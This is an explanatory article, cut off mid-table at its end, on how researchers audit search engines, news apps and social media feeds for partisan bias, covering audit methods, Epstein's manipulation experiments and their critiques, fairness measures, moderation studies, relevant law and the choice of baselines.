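# Auditing Search Engines, News Apps and Social Feeds for Partisan Bias

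## What is audited and why it is disputed

Search engines, news apps and social media feeds supply much of the political news people read and watch. None of them can show everything, so each selects some items and puts them in order. This is called curation, whether software, editors or both do it. An audit is a systematic test of what such a system shows, and outsiders usually carry it out without seeing the system's code. Both sides of American politics have accused these services of favouring the other, and a political audit is a way to check this.

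### How curation works

Before anyone types a query, a search engine uses programs called crawlers to follow links across the web and copy the pages they find into an index. When a query arrives, the software pulls matching pages from the index and scores each one on signals such as how well its words fit the query, how many other sites link to it and how recent it is. It lists the pages with the highest scores first. Google told the Los Angeles Times that its algorithms are blind to politics and rank news by timeliness, relevance and authoritativeness (*This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left*, 2019).

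Search engines also suggest queries as the user types. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (Haak and Schaer, 2022) points out that these suggestions are based on earlier searches, so they can reinforce themselves. Its example is Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, who took legal action against Google in 2012 over defamatory suggestions attached to her name. The press coverage led more people to search for those phrases and click on them.

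A news app draws on a smaller set of articles, those from publishers it has accepted. It groups articles about the same event, ranks the events and selects which outlet's version to put first. Google News leaves most of this to software. At Apple News, staff editors choose the top stories, and software fills much of the space below based on what the reader follows and opens.

To build a ranked social feed, such as "For You" on X or TikTok, the software gathers candidate posts for each user from followed accounts and often from strangers. It predicts how likely the user is to like, share, reply to or keep watching each post, then adds those predictions into one score using weights set by the company. Posts are ranked by that score. A chronological feed shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first.

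People influence all of these systems, even where no editor picks stories. Engineers decide what raises an item's score, moderators remove posts, and paid raters judge samples of search results so the company can test changes to its ranking.

Most of these systems also personalise what a user sees according to location, history or behaviour. This makes them hard to test, because a researcher who searches from one desk learns only what the system shows there, and other users may see something else.

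### What an audit is

The idea that a ranking can be rigged is older than the web. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines launched in 1960 and later put in travel agencies. The airline's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, even when it was not the best, and they tuned the ranking to put American's own flights there. Rivals complained and regulators investigated. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, then told Congress that the airline had built the system to favour its own flights. In 1984 the government required booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

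No such federal rule covers search engines or feeds in the United States, though European Union law requires both to disclose the main factors behind their rankings. Sandvig and colleagues doubt that even reading the full code would settle much. When Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did. Rankings also depend on the data the code processes. Sandvig and colleagues propose instead to give a system inputs and observe its outputs, a method they borrow from field tests for discrimination. Economists at the US housing department developed such tests in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In a later version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés with randomly assigned names, such as "Emily" or "Lakisha". If the résumés with the name "Emily" get more replies, the name is the likely reason.

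The method used in housing tests does not transfer exactly to software. Those tests estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, and no single landlord mattered much. An audit of Google examines one company, which makes it somewhat like a prosecution and gives Google a reason to resist.

Auditors collect their evidence in four main ways:

- **Automated queries.** A script sends the same searches from chosen places and saves the results. Before the 2024 elections to the European Parliament and the US presidency, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, ran bots from five European countries and 15 US counties and collected about 4,360 first pages of results. The auditor controls everything except the thing under test, but a bot has no real history and the auditor has to guess what real people type.
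- **Recordings from real users.** Volunteers install software that saves what they see. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, recruited 187 people to run a browser extension, and found little evidence that personalisation was sealing them into partisan "filter bubbles". Recordings capture actual exposure. Volunteers may not resemble the public, though, and they differ from one another in many ways at once, so causes are hard to isolate.
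- **Simulated accounts.** Software imitates a user, for instance by following only conservative politicians, and logs what the feed then delivers. The literature calls these accounts sock puppets. They come closest to the résumé test, since two accounts can differ in a single respect, but an account that scrolls like a machine may not get the feed a person would get.
- **Randomised experiments.** Researchers assign real people by chance to different rankings or feeds and compare the groups afterwards. This is the design for finding out what curation does to people, and researchers have used it on X to see whether the ranked feed changes political opinions.

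### The accusations

On August 28, 2018, President Trump wrote that Google had "RIGGED" its results for "Trump News" and that 96% of them came from "National Left-Wing Media" (Trump, 2018, *Tweets of August 28, 2018*). Google denied it. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, traced the figure to a post by Paula Bolyard, an editor at the conservative site PJ Media. She had searched Google News for "Trump" and counted the first 100 results, nearly 29% of which came from CNN, according to LarrysWorld's *President accuses Google of “rigged” news results*. KQED, a California public broadcaster, reported that she used a list by the television host Sharyl Attkisson to decide which outlets were left-wing. Bolyard called the test "not scientific". Jacobson (2018), in *No, 96% of Google news stories on Trump aren’t from left-wing outlets*, rated Trump's statement false.

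The count used a single search term and one person's list of who counts as left-wing, so it could not show that the results were rigged. They could still have been unbalanced. AllSides, a company that rates the political lean of news outlets, analysed Google News on the day of the tweets. It reported in the Washington Examiner's *Google News is heavily biased* (2018) that the left got 13 times as much coverage as the right and more than twice as much as the centre, but that it saw no evidence of intentional rigging. In a much larger audit, Stanford researchers collected the first page of Google Search results for every candidate for federal office in 2018, over six months. They found no bias for or against either party, according to Stanford News' *Search results not biased along party lines, Stanford scholars find*. Both findings can be right, because the Stanford audit covered searches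 for candidates' names in the general search engine, not Google News.

Later the left complained too. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X and campaigned for Trump in 2024, and critics accused him of tilting its feed to the right. TikTok faced similar accusations in January 2026, when investors including Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is a Trump ally, took over its US business. The right has also kept complaining. In the summer of 2026 the Media Research Center, a conservative group, accused Apple News and Google News of keeping stories critical of a Democratic Senate candidate out of their top feeds, and Google called the group's method flawed, according to Straight Arrow News' *Google disputes report it shielded Abdul El-Sayed from critical news stories*.

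### Skew and political bias

Much of the dispute comes from using the word "bias" for two different things. A skew is a measured difference in how much content from each political side a system shows. Political bias is a systematic skew that violates a stated standard of fair treatment. AllSides' ratio of 13 to one is a skew on one day. Anyone who calls it bias has to say what the ratio should have been and show that the departure from it persists. If left-leaning outlets publish far more articles about Trump than right-leaning ones do, a random sample of everything published would also lean left.

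People who agree about a skew can therefore disagree about whether it is bias. Robert Epstein, a California psychologist and prominent critic of Google, told the Los Angeles Times that Breitbart, a strongly right-leaning site, deserves more prominence in search results because so many people read it. Safiya Noble, a professor at UCLA, objected to the idea that a search engine should offset the work of large, trained newsrooms with "disinformation sites". Measuring the skew cannot settle this disagreement, because Epstein judges results by readership and Noble judges them by quality.

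Crandall's airline biased its ranking on purpose and admitted it, but a ranking can also break a standard of fairness unintentionally.

### The search engine manipulation experiments

A skew would matter little in practice if the order of results never changed anyone's mind. Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested whether it does in five experiments, published in 2015, and called what they found the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein (2023) reprinted the experiments in *America's Digital Shield*, along with his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

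In the first experiment, 102 people in San Diego read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, rivals in Australia's 2010 election, and said whom they would vote for. The researchers chose a foreign election so that participants would have no settled view. Participants then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine, where everyone could open the same 30 real results, listed over five pages. Only the order differed. One group of 34 saw the results most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last, a second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw the two sides alternate. All participants then said again whom they would vote for.

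Epstein and Robertson summarised the change in a figure they named "vote manipulation power", or VMP:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people in the two groups with slanted rankings who, before searching, backed the candidate their rankings favoured, and x′ is the number who did so afterwards. In the first experiment x was 31 (8 for Gillard in her group and 23 for Abbott in his) and x′ was 46, which gives 15/31, or 48.4%. In later experiments the researchers disguised the slant by moving a result for the other candidate onto the first page.

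| Participants | Election | VMP | Showed no awareness of the slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 in San Diego, no disguise | Australia 2010 | 48.4% | 75% |
| 102 in San Diego, rival result in fourth place | Australia 2010 | 63.3% | 85% |
| 102 in San Diego, rival result in third place | Australia 2010 | 36.7% | 100% |
| 2,100 online, across the US | Australia 2010 | 37.1% | 91.4% |
| 2,150 undecided voters in India | India 2014, under way | 10.6% | 99.5% |

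Epstein and Robertson concede that the awareness figures are probably too high, because they asked participants only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" them.

The VMP figures also need care. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects in *Watching the watchers* that the measure adds together gains in groups that the researchers pushed in opposite directions, while a real manipulator would push only one way. In the large online experiment, Gillard gained 172 votes in her group of 700 (25%), and Abbott gained 88 in his (13%). The average is under 19%, about half the VMP. Yet Epstein and Robertson describe VMP as the share of undecided voters whom rankings can sway when they discuss elections. Zweig also notes that they ignored the drift in the control group, where Gillard gained 44 votes. Subtracting that drift leaves a shift of about 18 percentage points toward Gillard and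 19 toward Abbott. These effects are smaller than the VMP but still large for a few minutes of searching.

To get from the laboratory to an election, Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that slanted rankings could overturn:

W = i × u × VMP

where i is the share of voters with internet access and u is the share of those who are undecided. If 80% are online, 10% of them are undecided and VMP is 25%, then W is 2% of the vote. Zweig rejects this formula because of the doubling in VMP, but here the objection seems to go too far. A voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, which moves the margin by two. If the undecided start out evenly split between two candidates, the formula is right. The doubtful part is the number that goes into it.

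India is the best guide to that number, because the participants there were real voters who were mid-campaign and knew the candidates well. Zweig calculates that the favoured candidates gained between 2% and 4% of their groups in that experiment, which had no control group. Zweig traces the paper's headline claim of a shift of "20% or more" to a second calculation on the Indian data. Epstein and Robertson left out 56 people who had reacted against the slant, reasoning that a search company would know not to target them, and VMP rose from 10.6% to 19.8%. Excluding such people would raise the figure in any experiment. The often-repeated 80% comes from moderate Republicans in the online experiment, one of many subgroups the researchers examined, and Zweig compares this to throwing a die until you get a run of sixes. Epstein's group nonetheless wrote in *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025)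 that biased results can easily shift "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters".

The mock search engine experiment differed from a real election in other ways. Its rankings were nearly as slanted as the 30 pages allowed, and real results may not be. Participants voted again immediately after searching, and Epstein and Robertson accept that the effect may be transient. They expect repeated exposure to strengthen it, and Epstein's group has since reported growing shifts in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025), but voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side.

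### Epstein's vote estimates and the replies

Epstein then estimated that Google had shifted between 2.6 million and 10.4 million votes to Hillary Clinton in the 2016 election. Kruzel (2019), in *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results*, described the study behind this estimate. The researchers recruited 95 people, 21 of them undecided, and collected their election searches over the 25 days up to the vote. They paid online workers to judge whether the results favoured a candidate, and on average the workers judged that they favoured Clinton.

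Ryan Singel of Stanford Law School complained to Kruzel that the researchers never defined a biased result. They had also excluded Gmail users' searches, which showed less bias, because they thought Google might have identified those users and sent them unbiased results. This is a serious flaw because it assumes the hypothesis in order to discard evidence against it. Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University said the paper gave too little information to check how the researchers had converted 95 people's searches into millions of votes. Kruzel asked Epstein for the formula and got no answer. Google replied that it had never re-ranked results "to manipulate political sentiment".

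For the 2018 midterms, Epstein tracked 47,300 searches by dozens of undecided voters in three California districts that Democrats had won. Mainstream newspapers dominated Google's results, while Yahoo and Bing more often showed sites such as Breitbart. According to the Los Angeles Times, he projected from this that Google's choice of sources had persuaded 35,455 undecided people to vote Democratic. Epstein did observe a difference in skew between the search engines, but his vote total depends on whether the laboratory effect carries over to real voters and on how many undecided voters use Google to make up their minds, which Ramesh Srinivasan of UCLA questioned. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress that the company had investigated Epstein's work and found its method flawed.

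Epstein's claims about 2016 have become stronger. When Trump inflated the estimate to 16 million votes in 2019, Epstein told Kruzel, "I have never said that Google deliberately manipulated the 2016 election." In his 2023 testimony, he told senators that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes in 2016 "using subliminal techniques". By then he had a far larger panel, with software on the computers of more than 13,000 voters. This addresses the complaint about sample size but not the one about converting results into votes. He also predicted that Google would be able to shift between 6.4 million and 25.5 million votes in 2024 if no monitoring system was in place. Because he was running such a system himself, finding no manipulation in 2024 would not have counted against the prediction.

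## How political bias differs from discrimination against a group

Auditors took their basic method from field tests for racial discrimination and many of their measures from research on discrimination by software. These measures only partly apply to politics, because a political view differs from race or sex in ways that change what an unequal result means.

*Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, uses "discrimination" for treatment that systematically disadvantages one social group. An employer who rejected left-handed applicants would be acting arbitrarily, but those applicants could find work elsewhere. Race and gender, by contrast, have limited people's access to jobs, credit, housing and education at the same time, and children usually inherit both their parents' race and the disadvantage that comes with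 it. Researchers use the term "protected attribute" for a trait that should not influence a decision.

### Measuring discrimination against a group

Suppose hiring software screens 100 men and 100 women. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 24 |
| Unqualified and selected | 5 | 7 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 31% |
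| Share of qualified applicants rejected | 20% | 20% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 10% | 10% |

One measure compares selection rates. It calls the software fair if

P(selected | man) = P(selected | woman)

where the bar means "given that the applicant is". The software fails, with a gap of 14 percentage points. The women's rate is 69% of the men's, and under a rule of thumb that US regulators adopted in 1978, anything below 80% counts as evidence of a discriminatory effect.

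Another measure compares error rates. It requires

P(rejected | qualified man) = P(rejected | qualified woman)

P(selected | unqualified man) = P(selected | unqualified woman)

The same software passes, since it wrongly rejects 20% of each group and wrongly selects 10% of each.

This conflict is not a quirk of the example. Let q be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of qualified people selected and f the share of unqualified people selected. Then

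selection rate = q × t + (1 − q) × f

With t at 0.8 and f at 0.1, the formula gives 0.45 for the men and 0.31 for the women. If q differs between groups while t and f do not, the selection rates can match only when t equals f, meaning the software selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. An auditor therefore has to choose between equal selection rates and equal error rates. Equal error rates make sense only if the auditor trusts the judgement of who is qualified, and a prejudiced assessor could have made that judgement.

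Neither measure reveals whether the software took sex into account. For that, auditors use matched pairs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of résumés, one for a Black applicant and one for a White applicant, and calculated

gap = [P(yes | White) − P(yes | Black)] × 100

In a matched design, only pairs in which the two applicants get different answers affect the gap. If, in 1,000 pairs, only the White applicant gets a yes in 60 and only the Black applicant does in 40, the gap is two percentage points.

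A matched test detects unequal treatment, where the attribute itself changes the decision. Unequal results can also come from a single rule that ignores the attribute but affects one group more. For example, a strength test for firefighters would exclude more women than men. Many arguments about political bias confuse these two causes of unequal results.

### What changes when the attribute is a political view

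A search engine or feed usually ranks content, not people. Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020), in *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, carried the group measures over by treating a viewpoint as the protected attribute. In their example, someone searches for "Should Zoos Exist?" and the ranking is fair if a page's stance on zoos has no influence on its position. One of their measures compares the top of the list with the list as a whole:

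nDD = (1/Z) × Σ [1 / log₂(i + 1)] × |share in the top i − share in the whole list|

The share is the proportion of pages with the protected viewpoint, and the sum covers every position i. The logarithm gives the top positions more weight because users look at them most. Z is the sum for the most unfair possible order, so the worst score is 1.

Suppose a search returns four results, two for zoos and two against. If both pages in favour come first, the score is 1. If the two sides alternate, it falls only to 0.65, because one side has to come first. No order of these four results scores lower, so auditors should compare a short list's score with the lowest it could reach, not with zero. The measure also doesn't show which side is favoured, and it cannot detect omissions, so a search engine that dropped nearly every page against zoos could still get a good score for how it ordered the rest.

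It is also less clear who suffers from an unfair ranking. If the victims are publishers, the auditor should check whether comparable articles get comparable positions. If they are readers, the auditor should check whether they can easily find a range of views. A ranking could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

People can change their political views but not their race, but this difference is a poor reason to dismiss political bias. One common account holds that discrimination is wrong because people cannot control the trait it targets. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that this account cannot explain what is wrong with religious discrimination, since people can change their religion. Other accounts can, such as the objection that discrimination expresses contempt for a group, and they apply equally to someone who loses a job for being a conservative or a socialist.

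The more important difference is that a political view may rest on factual claims, which can be false. Opposition to vaccination often comes with claims about what vaccines do, whereas being Black or female involves no claim at all. In *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025), David Broniatowski of George Washington University says that Facebook's misinformation policies led it to remove vaccine-sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine ones. Sceptics had increasingly presented vaccine refusal as a civil right, a message associated with conservatism, so the policies probably affected right-leaning content more. Facebook also appears to have removed some pro-vaccine content, and Broniatowski blames flawed enforcement rather than political bias.

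Auditors also lack an agreed list of viewpoints. Racial categories are disputed too, but laws and censuses provide a working list. Draws and colleagues use a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support, which they call one possible choice. A page rated zero, or neutral, on that scale may be balanced, free of opinion or irrelevant. The midpoint is even harder to define in party politics, because a position that is moderate in one country may be radical in another.

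An audit that compares only left with right can also miss a bias altogether, because it may average away differences within each side. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes work by Lerner and Yvon on how well language models translate speeches from the European Parliament. The models did better with the traditional left and right than with the radical left and far right. They also did badly with the Greens, so neither left–right position nor distance from the centre explains the pattern.

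Political lean may correlate with qualities that a ranking is supposed to reward. *ACROCPoLis* (2023), a paper on how to describe fairness disputes, discusses an audit of YouTube's search engine that found more left-leaning videos in the top three results than their share of the videos in the study would predict. The paper argues that if viewers preferred those videos, it is debatable whether the skew was unfair. The audit did not directly measure viewers' politics. A video site can reasonably argue that its job is to serve its viewers' tastes, whereas an employer could not defend racial discrimination by pointing to customers' tastes. Whether popularity should count, though, depends on the baseline the auditor picks.

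### Unequal results under one rule

Accuracy and civility raise the same difficulty when companies remove content. Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, set out two tests for it. The simple test requires equal removal rates:

P(removed | left) = P(removed | right)

The other requires equal rates only among items that are alike in the respects that could justify removal, written J:

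P(removed | left, J) = P(removed | right, J)

This is the error-rate test in a more general form, with J in the place of "qualified".

They applied both to 84,068 comments on 258 political YouTube videos, counting a comment as removed if it disappeared between January and June 2018. Comments under right-leaning videos disappeared significantly more often, so YouTube failed the simple test. But those comments also contained more swearing, and the videos had more dislikes. The researchers summarised such differences in a propensity score, the estimated probability that a comment with given characteristics was posted under a left-leaning video. When they compared comments with similar scores, the gap was no longer significant.

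The result depends on which variables J includes. Swearing is an obvious candidate. Dislikes are doubtful because political opponents can dislike a video in large numbers, and controlling for dislikes would then make removals that the opponents caused look justified. The researchers also classified the politics of the video, not the comment, and a left-wing viewer may well swear under a right-wing video. A gap that is not statistically significant may still exist.

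Researchers studied Twitter account suspensions in a 2024 *Nature* paper (summarised in Mosleh, 2024, *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*). They identified 100,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and drew a random sample of 9,000, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4 to one.

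The researchers then looked at what these users had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, 20 each from the mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake-news categories. The Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Since conservatives often accuse fact-checkers of leaning left, Mosleh and colleagues also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and the difference remained. It held even when only Republicans did the rating, according to MIT Sloan, co-author David Rand's business school. The researchers found similar patterns in seven other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

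A neutral rule could produce such a gap. Suppose a company suspends 30% of heavy sharers of low-quality links and 2% of everyone else, whatever their politics. If 60% of one side and 10% of the other are heavy sharers, it will suspend 18.8% of the first group and 4.8% of the second. The inputs are invented, but the resulting suspension rates are close to the Twitter rates, even though the rule treats both sides the same.

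Mosleh and colleagues established that the suspension gap is not in itself evidence of political bias, but they say they did not establish that Twitter was unbiased. They knew which accounts Twitter had suspended but not why. Broniatowski notes that Twitter removed 70,000 accounts linked to QAnon, a conspiracy movement, after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and some of the suspensions in the sample may have been part of that purge. A chart from the paper, reproduced in Iyer (2024), *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation*, describes political orientation as "not a unique predictor of getting suspended", meaning that other features of the accounts also predicted suspension. Such observational data cannot fully separate those features from politics. Rand adds that the sample does not represent Americans in general, and that the argument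 would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation.

Rating whole sites is also crude, because an unreliable site can publish a true story. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) instead used judgements of individual posts from Community Notes, the system on X in which users propose corrections to posts and other users vote on them. A note counts as helpful only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Of 218,382 notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, 60% concerned posts by Republicans. Among the 19,569 rated helpful, the share was 70%, 2.3 times the share for Democrats.

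The gap between Republicans and Democrats was wider among notes that won agreement across party lines. It should have been narrower if Democrats had simply been flagging their opponents. In a random sample of 474,394 English posts, Democrats had also written more than Republicans. But that sample covered posts on any subject, so Republicans may still have written more of the widely read political posts that attract notes. Renault and colleagues adjusted for follower numbers, posting volume and topic when they calculated how likely a proposed note was to succeed, and notes on Republican posts were still more likely to succeed.

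Justin Huang and two colleagues at the University of Michigan studied volunteer moderators in more than 100 local communities on Reddit. Huang told Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, that moderators on both sides were more likely to remove comments opposed to their own politics. If one side were merely ruder than the other, left-leaning and right-leaning moderators should both remove more of its comments. That the pattern reverses with the moderator's politics suggests that moderators are treating the two sides unequally.

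Evidence of a neutral rule does not settle whether a company is biased, because someone chose the rule. *Relative notions of fairness* suggests asking whether a criterion serves its stated purpose. An employer that needs accountants can require an accounting credential even if fewer members of one group have it. If the credential has nothing to do with the job, requiring it may amount to excluding that group directly. By the same reasoning, a company that suspends people for sharing unreliable news should be able to show that its rule identifies unreliable news and that it enforces the rule equally on both sides. The unequal result is a good reason to request this evidence.

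### Peters's argument about weaker norms

The philosopher Uwe Peters thinks political bias in software is more dangerous in one respect than racial or gender bias. In *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), he defines political bias as output that tends to break a moral or social standard and so unfairly favours or harms people, groups or content because of their political orientation. He sets aside personalised feeds and deliberate content policies, where it is hard to say what is unfair, and focuses on decisions where politics should be irrelevant, such as hiring.

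He first argues that software can acquire political bias in the same ways as racial or gender bias. People may label the training data unfairly, as when recruiters who dislike conservatives mark conservative applicants' CVs "unsuitable" and the software learns from those labels. The data may also be unrepresentative. Software trained on hiring in Silicon Valley, where conservatives and the radical left are scarce, may treat either orientation as a sign of a poor candidate. Even accurate and representative data can produce bias. If liberal students have got lower grades because of some structural disadvantage, scholarship software may mark down a liberal applicant whose grades equal a conservative's. All this can happen without data on anyone's politics, because campaign work, a degree subject or a postcode can serve as a proxy.

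Norms also differ. People in democracies face strong disapproval for racism or sexism, but insulting political opponents is normal and sometimes applauded. Peters argues that this hostility extends to settings where it does not belong. He cites an experiment by Iyengar and Westwood in which Democrats and Republicans chose between two students for a scholarship. Most picked the student from their own party, even when the other had higher grades, and party influenced their choices more than race did. In surveys, many academics also said openly that they were willing to discriminate against colleagues with opposing politics.

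Peters concludes from this that political bias is more likely to get into software, that developers are less likely to notice it, and that it is harder to remove. Hiding one's politics offers less protection than it used to, because software can infer them. In a study by Michal Kosinski, face-recognition software shown one liberal and one conservative told them apart 72% of the time, compared with 55% for people. Peters also thinks the usual remedies work less well. Politically mixed development teams may be hard to recruit and may quarrel, and a norm of political politeness could silence people with good reason to be angry.

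Peters answers several objections. One is that people choose their politics, and he replies that political orientation is partly inherited. Another is that developers would keep politics out of technical work, but academics are supposed to do the same, and the surveys suggest that many would not. A third is that software could pick up a bias against any irrelevant trait, such as hair colour. Peters replies that no deep social divide separates blondes from everyone else, so past decisions are much less likely to contain a strong pattern for the software to learn.

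Peters's argument is weaker on the step from social norms to software behaviour, because most of his evidence concerns people and his hiring examples are hypothetical. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested language models and found that they favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. The paper attributes this partly to alignment, the training meant to make models behave acceptably. This fits Peters's premise that social norms affect software, but the models were not neutral about race despite a strong norm against racism, and they penalised disabled candidates despite the norm against disability discrimination. The strength of a norm is therefore a poor guide to the size or direction of a bias.

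Peters's claim about detection also fits hiring better than news. Few people check whether recruitment software rejects socialists, but politicians and campaign groups constantly scrutinise Google and X for bias against their own side. They lack a shared standard, however, which Peters anticipates. He argues that people are slower to object when a bias hurts their opponents, and that they disagree about which views deserve protection.

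The philosopher Ulrik Franke also worried that classifying people as liberals or conservatives may entrench those positions, because people often conform to the labels they receive. Peters (2022), in *Algorithmic Political Bias Can Reduce Political Polarization*, responded that the bias can also have the opposite effect. If either is right, the software can change the attribute an auditor is trying to hold constant.

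### Political opinion in anti-discrimination law

US law reflects this difference in norms. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and later federal laws added age and disability. None of these laws covers political opinion in private companies, so in some states, as Peters notes, a private employer may reject an applicant for supporting a party the employer dislikes. Public employers have less freedom, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that the First Amendment bars them from firing most staff over party loyalty.

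Some cities go further than federal law. Seattle bans discrimination based on political ideology, and Washington, DC, bans it based on political affiliation, which it defines as belonging to or endorsing a party. In 2018, the conservative group Freedom Watch sued Google, Facebook, Twitter and Apple, alleging that they suppressed conservative content. It relied partly on the Washington law's ban on discrimination in places open to the public. A federal appeals court rejected that claim in 2020 because courts had read the ban as covering only physical places.

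Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination on grounds that include "political or other opinion", alongside sex, race and religion. It applies only in combination with another Convention right, such as freedom of expression, and people bring complaints against states, not companies. But a state can lose a case for failing to protect someone from a private employer. In *Redfearn v. United Kingdom* (2012), a bus driver lost his job after winning a council seat for the far-right British National Party. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his freedom of association, because British law gave employees with less than a year's service no effective way to challenge a dismissal over politics. Parliament removed the waiting period for such challenges in 2013, though political dismissals are still not automatically unfair in Britain.

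Peters lists the European Union among the places that protect political belief, which is only partly true. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers political opinion, but it mainly binds EU institutions and governments applying EU law. The EU directive on equal treatment at work covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not political opinion.

These laws protect people, and none of them entitles a left-wing or right-wing article to a particular place in a ranking. Someone challenging a ranking in court usually has to rely on other law, such as consumer protection, and in the United States the company can argue that its ranking is protected speech.

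## Choosing the standard that a skew is measured against

Every verdict of bias compares what a system showed with what it should have shown. The second part of the comparison is the baseline, the distribution of content that an audit treats as unskewed. As Pitoura, Tsaparas and colleagues (2017), in *On Measuring Bias in Online Information*, point out, nobody can define bias in content without one. Their measure is the largest gap on any side of a topic:

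bias = max |share shown − share in the baseline|

Suppose 70% of a search engine's results come from left-leaning outlets and 30% from right-leaning ones. The bias is 20 percentage points when measured against an even split, 5 points against a baseline of 65% to 35%, and zero against a baseline of 70% to 30%.

### Equal shares

The simplest baseline gives each side the same share. It assumes that readers should get both sides equally, whatever publishers write and voters think. Gezici, Lipani and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results*, used it to test the news results of Google and Bing on 57 controversial topics, such as abortion and medical marijuana. They chose it because science could not settle many of these debates, and because a proportional baseline would have required paying people to label far more articles. The second reason concerns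 cost rather than fairness, and it probably explains much of this baseline's popularity. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, notes that an even split makes coverage of two candidates easy to study. As a result, research has concentrated on partisan bias and paid less attention to which issues the media select.

A standard of equal shares appeals to whichever side publishes less, which in American online news is the right. Auditors often use this standard without saying so. AllSides' *Google News* reports that 73% of the outlets on the Google News home page over two weeks in 2025 were on the left, and presents this as bias. But in 2018 AllSides' chief executive, John Gable, attributed a similar result to "most news online and most news consumption online" coming from the left, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Google News results favor left-leaning media, report finds*. If Gable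 is right, Google News was reflecting what is published and read online, and its critics have to argue that it should offset that imbalance.

If the standard is equal shares, the result also depends on how the auditor groups parties into political families. With five families, each should get 20%, so a fringe party should get as much as the government. If the auditor splits one family in two, each of the six should get about 17%, and the two halves together should get 33% instead of 20%.

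American broadcasting has had this problem with its equal-time rule, which requires a station that gives airtime to one candidate to offer the same opportunity to rivals. In 1959 Lar Daly, a fringe candidate for mayor of Chicago, demanded airtime to match news footage of the sitting mayor. The regulator agreed, and Congress quickly exempted news programmes from the rule.

On factual questions, equal shares can mislead readers by presenting opposing views as more equal than the evidence supports, a problem called false balance. If someone searches for whether vaccines cause autism, an even split would give half the page to a claim that large studies have refuted. Gezici and colleagues left out topics of this kind, such as whether the Earth is flat. Excluding topics works for the clearest cases, but many political topics mix values with facts. A search about immigration can return articles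 on how many immigrants to admit, which is a question of values, and on how many crimes immigrants commit, which is a question of fact. The auditor then has to decide which claims count as settled, and people may dispute that decision along party lines.

### The supply of articles

A supply baseline measures skew against the mix of articles publishers produced. It assumes every published article deserves the same chance of selection. Search companies and their defenders have reason to like it, because it makes publishers responsible for any skew in what they publish.

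Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Search as News Curator*, examined Top Stories, the box of news links that Google often places above its other results. Each day from October 30 to November 30, 2017, they picked hard-news topics from Google's list of trending stories and chose one search term for each, for a total of 188 distinct terms. A script searched each term once a minute for 24 hours, in a browser with no history, and saved the three articles in the box, collecting 6,302 links in total. They measured the outlets' politics with scores based on the declared politics of the Facebook users who shared each site.

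Left-leaning outlets supplied 3,305 of the articles and right-leaning outlets 1,028, a ratio of 3.2 to one. To estimate what Google could have chosen from, Trielli and Diakopoulos searched GDELT, a global news database, for the same terms and dates. They found 178,979 articles from left-leaning outlets and 79,200 from right-leaning ones, a ratio they reported as 2.2 to one.

Top Stories over-represented the left by a factor of 3.2 relative to equal shares, and by a factor of about 1.45 (3.2/2.2) relative to supply. It showed about 18 articles for every 1,000 left-leaning articles in GDELT, and about 13 for every 1,000 right-leaning ones.

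The choice of what to count also matters. The table repeats the calculation for the study's other counts, using unrounded figures. An article counts as one appearance each time the script finds it in the box.

| Counted in Top Stories | Left per right | Baseline | Left per right in baseline | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 3.21 | Equal shares | 1.00 | 3.21 |
| Articles | 3.21 | Articles in GDELT | 2.26 | 1.42 |
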